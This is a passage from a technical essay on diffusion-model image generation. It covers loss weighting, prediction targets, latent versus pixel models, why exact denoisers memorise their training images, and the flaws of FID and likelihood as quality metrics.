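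| Mean of the reverse step | Plain squared error | unstable | unstable |
| Noise | Full bound, fixed variances | 7.67 | 13.51 |
| Noise | Plain squared error | 9.46 | 3.17 |

The first row is the closest to the 2015 recipe, though it uses a much better network. Fixing the variances instead of learning them lowered the FID from 23.69 to 13.22. With the full bound, it made almost no difference whether the network predicted the mean or the noise. With plain squared error, predicting the noise gave the best images in the table, while predicting the mean failed.

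The weighting of the noise levels can't explain that failure, because plain squared error on the mean, rewritten as an error in the noise, gives all 1,000 levels weights within a factor of about ten of each other. The more likely cause is that the correction the network has to make is so small. At level 500, the mean is almost a copy of the noisy image, with about 1% of the noise subtracted. If the network's copy is off by 0.01 per pixel, the implied error in the noise is about as large as the noise itself. A network that outputs the noise doesn't have this problem, because the copying happens outside the network.

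The last two rows differ only in the loss weighting. Dropping the factors from the bound cut the FID from 13.51 to 3.17 but slightly worsened the bound on the likelihood, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. The loss closer to the original goal of maximum likelihood therefore gave much worse images. Both losses have the same optimum, but neither network reached it, and a better bound did not mean better images. Ho and colleagues calculated that more than half of their best model's bits described differences of about 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which are too small to see. The full bound puts a lot of weight on nearly clean images, where only such differences are left to learn.

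One data set isn't enough to show that this pattern is general. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures, Ho and colleagues had tuned their settings on it, and they trained each final model only once. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal (2021) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and on the more varied ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. They used 4,000 noise levels and a schedule that adds noise more slowly. Their hybrid loss adds 0.001 times the bound to the plain squared error so that the network can learn the variances.

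| Loss | ImageNet: bits per dimension | ImageNet: FID | CIFAR-10: bits per dimension | CIFAR-10: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | 3.68 | 27.0 | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| Hybrid | 3.62 | 28.0 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Full bound | 3.57 | 56.7 | 2.94 | 11.47 |

The full bound gave the best likelihood and by far the worst images on both data sets. It was also hard to optimize, because its terms differ greatly in size and make its gradient noisy. On ImageNet, a network trained on the hybrid loss at first reached a better likelihood than one trained on the bound. Nichol and Dhariwal reduced the gradient noise by sampling the noise levels with large terms more often and giving those terms less weight to compensate. The table's results for the bound include this fix, so noisy gradients don't explain the poor images.

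Other choices helped on one data set but not on another. With plain squared error, the new noise schedule improved the FID on ImageNet from 31.3 to 27.0 but slightly worsened it on CIFAR-10, from 2.90 to 3.05.

### Why equivalent losses differ in a finite network

With an unlimited network, the loss weighting would not matter, because the best prediction at one noise level doesn't depend on the prediction at another. A finite network has to use the same parameters for every noise level, so improving its predictions at one level can make them worse at another.

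Suppose a denoiser for the one-pixel data can only multiply the noisy value by a number $k$, and must use the same $k$ at $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. The best $k$ would be 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.8 at $\sigma = 0.5$. Minimizing squared error in the clean image gives a compromise of 0.62. Minimizing squared error in the noise gives 0.71, because it counts mistakes at $\sigma = 0.5$ four times as much as those at $\sigma = 1$. A denoiser with a separate $k$ for each level would learn 0.5 and 0.8 with either loss.

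Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested this on real networks in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*. They trained U-Nets from the same random starting weights on CIFAR-10 and on 64 by 64 images of faces, changing only the loss weighting and the network's output. The velocity weighting, which is the usual one in flow matching, emphasises lightly noised images. The equal weighting is plain squared error in the clean image. The classical weighting, which comes from training ordinary image denoisers, emphasises very noisy images. The table gives the FID for each combination.

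| Loss weighting | CIFAR-10: clean-image output | CIFAR-10: velocity output | Faces: clean-image output | Faces: velocity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 4.89 | 3.90 | 14.54 | 4.45 |
| Equal | 16.02 | 10.29 | 19.87 | 18.83 |
| Classical | 71.07 | 116.18 | 85.44 | 133.93 |

All of these losses have the same best denoiser, yet the FIDs on CIFAR-10 range from 3.90 to 116.18.

A trade-off between noise levels is only part of the explanation. With velocity output, the velocity weighting denoised test images at least as well as the equal weighting at all five noise levels that Gagneux and colleagues tabulated, including the noisiest. They suggest a reason from regression statistics, though they don't claim to have proved it. When some targets are less predictable than others, giving those less weight produces the best estimates. Very noisy images are compatible with many originals,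 so even a perfect denoiser makes large errors on them, and with equal weighting these unavoidable errors dominate training.

Too much emphasis on nearly clean images also worsens results. A weighting that emphasized them more raised the FID on CIFAR-10 to 36.66, which fits the poor results Ho and colleagues got from the full bound.

Predicting velocity beat predicting the clean image in every setting that produced decent images. Gagneux and colleagues think this is because the velocity form adds the network's output, scaled by the noise level, to the noisy image. When there is no noise, the input therefore comes back unchanged without the network having to learn this. But they tested only U-Nets on small images.

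### Compressing the images first

Larger pictures take more computation to denoise, so most image and video generators work on compressed codes instead of pixels. Chopra and Chopra (2026), who run the video-generation company Linum, describe the usual design, called latent diffusion, in *Training Text-to-Image Models 3.6× Faster*. The designers first train a variational autoencoder and then freeze it. A diffusion model learns to generate the autoencoder's codes, and the decoder turns each new code into a picture.

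Linum's earlier model turned each 8 by 8 block of pixels into 16 numbers, which shrank a 256 by 256 image from 196,608 numbers to 16,384. The reduction matters because many of these models are transformers, which split their input into pieces called tokens and compare every token with every other one. The computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) lists 1,120 billion operations for one pass through ADM, an early pixel-space model, on a 256 by 256 image, and 119 billion for the latent model DiT-XL.

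In latent diffusion, the network still regresses on the noise or the velocity, but its training data are now an autoencoder's codes. The denoising objective therefore no longer covers the whole system. If the autoencoder loses a detail, the diffusion model cannot restore it, however low its own loss falls. The autoencoder needs its own objective, and plain reconstruction error would make its pictures blurry. Chopra and Chopra trained theirs with absolute pixel error, a loss based on the features of a recognition network, and an adversarial loss. So a system that people call a diffusion model may also depend on a GAN's discriminator.

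Chopra and Chopra report that popular open models, including FLUX and Z-Image, compress images no further than one token per 16 by 16 pixels, because standard autoencoders reconstruct images poorly beyond that point.

### Back to pixels

Transformers could in principle skip the autoencoder and take large square patches of raw pixels as tokens, but many researchers had found that diffusion transformers broke down when each token held a lot of numbers. Li and He traced the breakdown to the prediction target. Real images probably lie near a low-dimensional surface, so a network can describe a patch of a photograph with far fewer numbers than the patch has pixel values. Random noise spreads in every direction, so it can't be compressed this way.

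They trained a plain transformer on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images, cut into patches of 16 by 16. Each patch holds 768 numbers, the same as the width of the network. They tried every combination of three outputs and three losses, then repeated all nine runs on 64 by 64 images with patches of only 48 numbers. The table gives the FIDs.

| Loss measured in | 256 px: clean-image output | 256 px: noise output | 256 px: velocity output | 64 px: clean-image output | 64 px: noise output | 64 px: velocity output |
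|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 10.14 | 379.21 | 107.55 | 5.76 | 6.20 | 6.12 |
| Noise | 10.45 | 394.58 | 126.88 | 3.56 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
| Velocity | 8.62 | 372.38 | 96.53 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.46 |

On the small images, all nine combinations of output and loss worked, and the loss mattered more than the output. On the large images, only networks that output the clean image worked, and they did so with every loss. Networks that output noise or velocity still failed after changes to how often training drew each noise level, which acts like weighting the loss.

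Any of these outputs can be converted into the others using the noisy image, but the choice determines whether the network has to preserve the noise through its layers. If the network outputs the clean image, subtracting that output from the exact noisy image gives the noise. If the network outputs the noise, all 768 random numbers for a patch have to pass through its layers without loss, and the layers also have to carry other information, such as the patch's position. Li and He got the same result in a toy experiment, where they hid two-dimensional data in a space of up to 512 dimensions and used a network 256 units wide. At 512 dimensions, only clean-image prediction recovered the data.

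The idea also implies that a narrower network could do well, and Li and He found that it did. They compressed each patch from 768 numbers to as few as 16 at the network's input without the model breaking down, and compressing to between 32 and 512 numbers improved the FID by up to 1.3 points. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which hold 12,288 numbers each, they got an FID of 4.82 on images of 1,024 by 1,024. The same design scored 4.37 at 256 by 256.

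Ho and colleagues had tried predicting the clean image in 2020 but dropped it because their early samples were worse. They were using a U-Net, whose extra connections carry fine detail around its narrow middle, so predicting noise did little harm. Both results hold because the best target depends on the network and the size of the tokens. Researchers kept predicting noise for years, and Li and He suggest this was partly for legacy reasons. The problem did not show in latent models because their tokens hold few numbers.

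The largest version of Li and He's model, JiT ("Just image Transformers"), reached an FID of 1.82 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, against 2.27 for DiT-XL. The best latent model in their comparison scored 1.13, but it relied on a vision network that other researchers had already trained.

JiT's score depended partly on a little noise that its sampler left in the picture. Lukovnikov, Müller and Fischer (2026), in *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement*, noticed that its code never let a certain divisor fall below 0.05, so the last steps stopped short of removing all the noise. Removing this limit from a mid-sized JiT raised the FID from 2.39 to 4.45. Adding faint random noise to the finished pictures brought it back down to 2.72.

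Lukovnikov and colleagues also found that JiT's images lacked sharpness and showed faint seams between patches. Training had drawn the cleanest 5% of noise levels only about once in 700,000 examples, so the network had little training on the final steps of generating an image. They kept the clean-image target but trained the model further with noise levels drawn evenly, and added a few small convolutional layers that work across the seams. With the corrected sampler and retuned settings, the mid-sized model started at an FID of 3.51. Further training alone lowered this to 2.72, and adding the new layers lowered it to 2.20.

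Chopra and Chopra had a similar experience when they moved from latent diffusion to pixels. JiT reproduced fine detail poorly on their captioned images, so they added a decoder. Their new model needed 3.6 times fewer GPU-hours than their latent one and produced images with four times as many pixels. They changed the network, the data representation and the prediction target together, so the saving doesn't show how much each change contributed.

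### How much the objective settles

Networks trained on the same denoising objective can produce very different results, because the objective determines only what a perfect network would output. On CIFAR-10, changing the loss weighting alone improved the FID of Ho and colleagues' noise-predicting network from 13.51 to 3.17. On large images, the choice of output decided whether JiT's transformer worked at all. Neither change was a reframing or an increase in scale. Much of the progress after 2015 therefore came from a third source, detailed engineering. How much came from the U-Net and the extra compute remains unclear, because the ablation by Ho and colleagues did not include the 2015 network.

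A defender of reframing can reply that the objective made this engineering possible. Denoising has fixed training targets, so researchers can change one component, train again and compare. Gagneux and colleagues could also measure the error at each noise level to see where a model went wrong. GANs are harder to study this way, because the standard version did badly with most of the network designs Gulrajani and colleagues tried. The theory also led to improvements, such as the loss that Ho and colleagues arrived at through the link between diffusion and score matching.

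The reply is right that experimenting was easy, but it goes too far if it credits the objective with everything the experiments found. Some denoising runs were unstable, six of JiT's nine combinations failed on large images, and better likelihood bounds went with worse pictures. Researchers found the better recipes by comparing FID, which was not part of the objective.

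## Why a perfectly trained diffusion model would copy its training images

A network that reached the exact minimum of the denoising loss could only reproduce its training images. A formula can compute this network's output directly from the training set, without any training.

### The formula for a perfect denoiser

The best denoiser outputs the average of a noisy image's possible originals. With a finite training set, the training images $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the only candidates. Training draws each of them equally often, so Bayes' rule gives the probability $w_i$ that the noisy image $x$ came from image $i$:

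$$D^*(x,\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\|x-y_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|x-y_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}.$$

A perfectly trained model outputs an average of the training images, weighted by how close each one is to the noisy input. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) show in *Beyond Sample Copying* that at very high noise every image counts equally, so the output is the average of the whole training set. As the noise approaches zero, the nearest training image gets all the weight.

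The one-pixel example is the case of two training images, black (−1) and white (+1). Expanding the squares gives $(x-1)^2 = x^2+1-2x$ and $(x+1)^2 = x^2+1+2x$. The shared part cancels, which leaves

$$D^*(x,\sigma) = \frac{e^{x/\sigma^2} - e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2} + e^{-x/\sigma^2}} = \tanh(x/\sigma^2).$$

Copying did no harm in that example, because the data distribution contained only black and white pixels. Suppose that every brightness from −1 to +1 were equally likely, but the training set contained just one black pixel and one white one. Given a noisy value of 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.25$, the best denoiser for the true distribution would output about 0.49. The formula gives $\tanh(8)$, which is 1.00 to two decimals, and a sampler using the formula would never produce a grey pixel.

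### From the formula to copies

At each step, a sampler without added noise moves the image part of the way to the denoiser's estimate, and at the last step it moves all the way. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the resulting feedback. As the sample gets closer to one training image, that image gets more weight in the average and the next step pulls the sample more strongly towards it, so the sample ends exactly on a training image.

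For images with many pixels, this happens early in generation. Two colour training images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 values each, and if these typically differ by 0.5, the squared distance between the images is about 768. After noise at $\sigma = 1$ is added to one of them, the odds that the result came from that image rather than the other are typically about $e^{384}$ to 1. In the one-pixel example, a value of 0.5 at the same noise level gave odds of only $e$ to 1. Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025) measured this on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*. The exact optimum already pointed towards a single training image less than a fifth of the way along the flow-matching path from noise to image.

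Collecting more images doesn't solve the problem. Yang (2022), in *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions*, cites a result on how slowly a finite sample approaches the distribution it came from. For data that fill a space of $d$ dimensions, halving the gap between the two takes roughly $2^d$ times as many samples. For images with 3,072 pixel values, that is a factor of about $10^{925}$. Photographs lie near a lower-dimensional surface, so the real factor is smaller.

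### The same defect in GANs

A GAN's best generator matches the distribution of the real images shown to the discriminator. In practice those are the $N$ training images, so the best generator outputs each of them with probability $1/N$ and nothing else. The best discriminator's output, $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, is 0 for any picture outside the training set, so it would reject even a flawless new photograph.

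Yang argues that any generative model flexible enough to match every distribution will match the training set if training runs to the end. That includes variational autoencoders, normalising flows and pixel-by-pixel prediction. A classifier that fits every training label can still be right about new photographs. But Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that, for a generator, copying the training images is incompatible with making new ones.

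This weakens the case for reframing. The condition that an objective have the right optimum assumed unlimited training images, but real training sets are finite. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality in a diffusion model's pictures must come from its failure to reach the optimum. The objective alone therefore can't explain why the method works. We also need to explain why training misses the optimum in a useful way.

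Vastola had proposed that trained networks avoid copying because their training targets are noisy, since each target comes from one image instead of the average. Bertrand and colleagues tested this by training networks on the exact average. On CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces, the results matched those from the usual targets and were sometimes better. The leading remaining explanations concern when training stops, how much of the picture each output depends on, and how smooth a function the network learns.

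### Training stops before copying begins

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With a network of 4 million weights, the pictures reached their best FID after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces the set contained. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. The period in which a network makes good new pictures therefore grows in proportion to the data.

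Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions first. The exact optimum for a large training set is very jagged at low noise, because it jumps from one training image to the next, and gradient descent takes a long time to reproduce the jumps. Yang had already proved something similar for simplified models, in which the learned distribution comes close to the true one during training before it converges to the training set.

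Longer training also shows the network each face more often, so repetition alone might cause copying. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, and larger sets still delayed copying in proportion to their size. In Marion and Wu's experiments, which used batches of 16 to 128 images, copying instead began after about the same number of passes through the data, regardless of the set's size. The teams' different optimisers and batch sizes may account for the disagreement.

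Marion and Wu trained U-Nets of 3 to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures. Larger networks began to copy sooner, but the best pictures they made before then were also better. Marion and Wu think it is mostly settled why large models don't copy: training them for long enough would exceed any reasonable budget. At 300 steps per image, a model could train on 160 million images for 48 billion steps before copying began. That figure is only an illustration, because Bonnaire and colleagues used plain gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, the optimiser most diffusion models use, reached the copying stage in far fewer steps.

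A larger model can copy its training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports the results of further training Stable Diffusion v2.1, a text-to-image model, on a smaller set of images. At first the loss fell on both training images and unseen ones. Then the two losses diverged, and by the end the generated pictures were twice as similar to their nearest training images as before, and some were replicas.

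FID does not detect this copying. When Bertrand and colleagues trained a network of 34 million weights on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it had a good FID against unseen test images while reproducing its training images. It stopped copying only when trained on more than about 3,000 pictures.

### Denoisers with a small window

Kamb and Ganguli looked at the network's design instead. In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends on a limited window of input pixels (locality), and the same weights apply at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output (translation equivariance). Neither property is compatible with the exact optimum, which compares whole images.

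They derived the best denoiser that obeys both restrictions, which has the same form as the formula above but with patches in place of images. For each pixel, the denoiser compares the surrounding window with every training patch of that size, from any position, and averages the patches' central pixels, giving closer matches more weight. Distant parts of a picture can then move towards patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic of those patches.

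Their simplest case is a training set of one all-black and one all-white image, with windows of 3 by 3 pixels. An unrestricted denoiser can produce only those two images, while the restricted one can produce any black-and-white image where each pixel matches the majority colour in its window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide qualify, because at least six of the nine pixels in every window match the centre, but stripes one pixel wide do not. If the window wraps around the edges, vertical stripes alone give about 4.9 million such images at 32 by 32 pixels.

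The example also shows that new pictures can be wrong. If the data distribution really contained only black and white images, every striped one would be a mistake. Kamb and Ganguli found that networks trained on pictures of clothing produced trousers with three legs. Their formula did too, because in the late steps the window is only about five pixels wide, too small to show how many legs the trousers have.

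To test the formula, they gave it and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. They fitted only the window size to the network, at each noise level. On four sets of small images, the formula explained a median of 89% to 96% of the variation in pixel values for networks made only of convolutions. For a U-Net with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the picture, it explained 77% on CIFAR-10, while the exact optimum explained 48%. Locality therefore explains small convolutional networks well but the designs now in common use only partly. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models that generate sequences of symbols, where copying also returns once the window covers the whole image.

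### Smoothness

The formula's output changes abruptly at low noise. In the one-pixel case, its slope at grey is $1/\sigma^2$, which is 1 at $\sigma = 1$ but 100 at $\sigma = 0.1$. Networks tend to smooth out such abrupt changes. According to *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), copying occurs when one training image dominates the average, and new images appear when the network spreads the weight over several neighbouring training images.

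Kaiser and Kollmann modelled the smoothing by blurring each training point with noise of size $\delta$. The denoiser then becomes

$$D_\delta(x,\sigma) = \frac{\delta^2 x + \sigma^2 D^*(x,\tilde\sigma)}{\tilde\sigma^2}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \sigma^2+\delta^2.$$

In the example where brightness can take any value and the training set holds one black and one white pixel, a blur of $\delta = 0.5$ changes the denoiser's output at 0.5 from 1.00 to 0.58. The correct output is 0.49, so the blurred denoiser is much more accurate than the perfectly trained one.

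Photographs are harder, because blurring one in every direction only gives a noisy copy of it. The smoothing has to run along the surface where photographs lie, towards other plausible pictures. Marion and Wu review theoretical work suggesting that score matching favours this kind of smoothing, but they list the role of the data's geometry as an open question.

### Where large models depart from the formula

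Kaiser and Kollmann examined EDM2, a family of large diffusion models trained on ImageNet. These models removed noise better from training images than from unseen ones, mostly at intermediate noise levels, and the gap grew with network size and training time. After long enough training, the error on unseen images rose. But *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) notes that a model can overfit its objective in this way and still generate new images. Stopping training before overfitting begins therefore does not fully explain why diffusion models generate new images.

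Song, Kim and colleagues argue in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (2025) that it matters which inputs a network gets wrong. Noise in many dimensions has a nearly constant length. With 3,072 pixel values and $\sigma = 1$, almost every noisy version of a training image lies between 54 and 57 units from the original. The noisy images used in training therefore lie in thin shells around the originals, and the sampler leaves these shells after a few steps.

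They compared four sizes of a diffusion transformer on ImageNet. Larger networks came closer to the exact formula inside the shells but departed further from it outside. When they added a moderate amount of noise to a training image and ran the largest network from there, it returned the original. That network had memorised its training images, but sampling from pure noise rarely reached the regions where it reproduced them.

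They then varied only the noisy inputs used in training. They computed the exact formula from a small set of images and trained networks to match it on noisy inputs made either from that set or from a much larger one. The networks generated new images when the inputs came from the small set, but copied images from the small set when the inputs came from the larger one, whichever design the researchers used. Since the same design could do either, locality can't be the only cause.

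Bertrand and colleagues let the exact formula control the first part of sampling and a trained network the rest. The images were still new when the formula controlled the first 20% of the path, but at 40% they were almost the same as the formula's copies. To produce new images, then, the network has to depart from the formula early, while there is still a lot of noise. This is hard to reconcile with Bonnaire and colleagues' emphasis on low noise.

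Nobody has settled how much each explanation contributes in a large model. Marion and Wu compared the theories in 2026, but their experiments used only U-Nets on CIFAR-10 because they thought a controlled comparison of architectures was too delicate.

### Copying in deployed models

The formula suggests that duplicated images and images with unique captions are most at risk of being copied. An image that appears 100 times in the training set gets 100 times the weight of a single copy. With a caption, the average covers only the images that match it, so if only one photograph matches, the average is that photograph.

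In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) looked for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images, generated 500 pictures for each, and looked for captions that repeatedly gave nearly identical results. When the prompt was one person's name, the model produced a near copy of a photograph of that person.

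Later searches for copied images needed fewer resources. In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025) collected 108 short product phrases from shopping websites, added a few words such as "blue" or "floral", and found that 43 of the phrases produced images with copied elements. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person. The paper compares its count with those of Nasr and colleagues, Somepalli and colleagues, and Webster.

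| Study | Prompts | Pictures per prompt | Copied images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 | 500 | 109 |
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Webster | 30,000 | 500 | 153 |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 | about 100 | 67 |

The rows measure different things. Nasr and colleagues counted only near-identical copies of a whole picture, while Yarkoni and colleagues counted templates, such as a person's pose that stays the same while the design on their shirt changes. The researchers also chose prompts to find copies, so the counts are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that these searches can miss images a model has memorised, and that there is no single figure for how much memorisation occurs.

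Nasr and colleagues also trained hundreds of models on CIFAR-10 and found that diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs. Both objectives have the same optimum on a finite training set, so the difference must come from how training approaches that optimum. One possible reason is that a GAN's generator never receives a training image, only gradients from the discriminator.

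### Can a useful failure count in an objective's favour?

Perhaps a good framing is one whose imperfect solutions are useful. When a network is trained to generate images directly with squared error, they aren't, because the optimal output is a blur and a partly trained network produces blurs too. A partly trained denoiser, however, can produce sharp new pictures.

This doesn't affect the first of the three conditions for a reframing, computability. The second, a right optimum, can't explain why one method did better than the others, because denoising, adversarial training and maximum likelihood all meet it with unlimited images and all fail it with a finite set. The third, learnability, needs a qualification, because gradient descent has to make progress toward the training optimum without reaching it.

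If we can only find out whether an objective has useful imperfect solutions by looking at the pictures, then calling it a good framing only restates that it worked. Some research avoids this circularity. Bonnaire and colleagues can estimate how much longer a larger training set will delay copying, and Kamb and Ganguli can predict individual pictures before seeing the network's output.

The shell experiment gives the best support for crediting the objective itself. An objective sets both the right answer and the inputs on which training checks it, and changing only the inputs turned new images into copies. But what a network does on other inputs depends on its design, and how long it can train before copying depends on the amount of data. Whether failing to learn the exact answer is useful also depends on the pictures. A small window works well for textures and backgrounds, whose distant parts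 vary independently, but it produces trousers with three legs.

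## Does the training objective measure image quality?

People who say image quality has become "assessable" may mean that a network can learn by lowering a loss, that researchers can rank finished models with a metric such as FID, or that somebody can tell which pictures people want. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. GANs and diffusion models supplied the loss. Researchers still disagree about the metric, and most of the work on matching what people want comes after the main training.

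### High likelihood, bad pictures

Likelihood has the strongest theoretical claim to be the right objective, yet a model can have an excellent likelihood and produce almost nothing but static. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, imagined mixing a very good model, $p$, with a useless one, $q$, that outputs random noise. To make a picture, the mixture uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ 99% of the time. The probability it gives to a real photograph is still at least a hundredth of what $p$ alone would give:

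$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

If 99% of a model's pictures were replaced with static, its log-likelihood would fall by at most $\log 100$ per image, which is 4.61 nats or 6.64 bits. Spread over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour photograph, this is about 0.002 bits per dimension. On CIFAR-10, the pixel-by-pixel model led Real NVP by 0.49 bits per dimension, so it would keep nearly all of its lead after such a replacement.

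For a single pixel, if $q$ always outputs grey, the same mixture gives black and white a probability of only 0.005 each, and the loss rises from 1 bit to 7.64. The loss adds up over an image's pixels while the penalty for mixing stays fixed, so the penalty becomes a smaller share of the total as images get larger.

The opposite failure is a lookup table that stores training images and outputs one at random. Its pictures look perfect, but it assigns zero probability to any new photograph. Adding imperceptible noise to the stored images barely helps. Theis and colleagues also replaced the static in their mixture with this table. The resulting model produces realistic pictures 99% of the time, and again loses at most 4.61 nats of log-likelihood.

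Real networks have a milder version of this mixture's problem. Nichol and Dhariwal, for example, got their best likelihoods and their worst images from the same loss. Theis and colleagues did not reject likelihood altogether. Although it is a poor test of image generation, it is a good test of how well a model fills in missing pixels. Given part of a real photograph, the mixture puts almost all its weight on $p$, so it fills in the rest about as well as $p$ does.

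Estimated likelihoods, such as the first GAN's 225 nats on handwritten digits, are even less reliable. When Theis and colleagues used the same method, samples from the true distribution scored 243, while a simple model based on k-means clustering scored 313. Because a crude model can score higher than real data, the small gap between the first GAN and the first diffusion model (220) means very little.

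### What the losses show during training

A GAN's loss depends on how good its current discriminator is. Suppose the one-pixel generator always outputs white, and the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs ½. The value function is then $-\log 4$, the same as for a perfect generator and a perfect discriminator. If both networks improve together, the loss curve can stay flat while the pictures get better, as Arjovsky and colleagues found.

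The denoising loss is easier to interpret because its targets are fixed. If two networks train on the same images with the same loss weighting, the one with the lower loss on unseen images is closer to the best denoiser. But even the best denoiser has a nonzero loss. On the one-pixel data at $\sigma = 1$, its average loss is about 0.45, so a network at 0.46 is nearly perfect. For photographs, nobody knows this minimum, so the loss doesn't show how much a network could still improve. The loss also averages over separate noise levels and doesn't measure how small errors add up when a sampler applies the network dozens of times.

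### FID in practice

Because neither loss ranks finished models well, researchers use Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). On ImageNet, they usually generate 50,000 images, 50 for each class, and compare them with the whole training set. Inception-v3 represents each image with 2,048 numbers, so the covariance matrix used in FID has about 2.1 million distinct entries. FID is still the main reported metric. In November 2026, *Hierarchical Diffusion Transformer for End-to-End Image Generation* reported an FID of 1.87, compared with 1.86 for JiT, Li and He's pixel transformer, which had trained for more than twice as long.

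In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Several recent generators score lower, so by FID their pictures are closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs are. Yet people can still easily tell the generated pictures from real ones.

FID also depends heavily on the number of images. Two sets of real photographs should score 0 against each other, but small sets differ by chance, which raises the score. On CIFAR-10, Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, got 24.3 with 2,000 photographs in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Lucic and colleagues got 5.19 with 10,000. This effect shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of images, so scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable.

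A deeper fault is that FID uses only the mean and covariance, which let a bell curve score a perfect 0 on the one-pixel data. Chen showed that this matters for real images too. Starting from random noise, Chen adjusted the pixels of 512 images until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as ImageNet's. The images still looked like noise but scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs. (Both scores are high because the sets are so small.) In *MIND*, Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) altered 4,096 copies of one picture, each too slightly for anyone to notice, and FID fell to 11.2% of its original value.

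Another weakness of FID is that it relies on Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) lists several studies in which FID and people ranked models differently on other kinds of images.

### A thousand people against FID

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of FID against human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants on 41 generative models, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces or bedrooms. Each participant saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated. A model's score was the share of images that participants got wrong, so a higher score meant more realistic images.

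Diffusion models fooled people significantly more often than any other kind of model on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and bedrooms, and did about as well as GANs on faces. FID often ranked the GANs higher. Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between people's answers and any common metric based on Inception features.

Lack of variety in the diffusion models does not explain why FID and human judges disagreed. It could have, because people judged one picture at a time. A generator that drew the same perfect robin every time would fool them, while FID would penalize the missing variety. To check for this, Stein and colleagues measured how varied each model's pictures were within a class. GigaGAN, a large GAN, was much less varied than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID.

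They traced much of the problem to the classifier. Heat maps showed that, in pictures of people, the regions that most affected FID were typically outside the face. When they kept the formula but took the features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images, the rankings agreed much better with people's. This metric is usually called FD-DINOv2.

The result weakens some comparisons between GANs and diffusion models. If FID tends to favour GANs, R3GAN's narrow FID lead over the diffusion model EDM on small ImageNet pictures doesn't mean people would prefer R3GAN's pictures.

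### Training directly on FID

Researchers had long treated FID as impractical for training, because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images and a training step uses perhaps a thousand. Yang and colleagues kept a running average of the mean and covariance over many recent batches and calculated gradients only for the current batch. They took generators that other researchers had already trained and trained them further to minimize FID directly.

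The table shows the results for one small generator when the loss was computed with different networks. Besides FID, the comparison uses a broader measure, which averages a ratio over six image-recognition networks. The ratio is the generated images' distance from the training set divided by the validation photographs' distance from it. Real photographs score 1 by definition, and lower is better.

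| Network that supplied the features for the loss | FID | Six-network ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the extra training) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2, trained to match images with captions | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 0.94 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception's features improved the images and cut their FID to less than half that of real photographs. But models trained on newer networks' features produced objects with better structure, despite far worse FIDs. So although a computer can calculate FID and gradient descent can lower it, the images with the lowest FID aren't the best, as the one-pixel example suggested.

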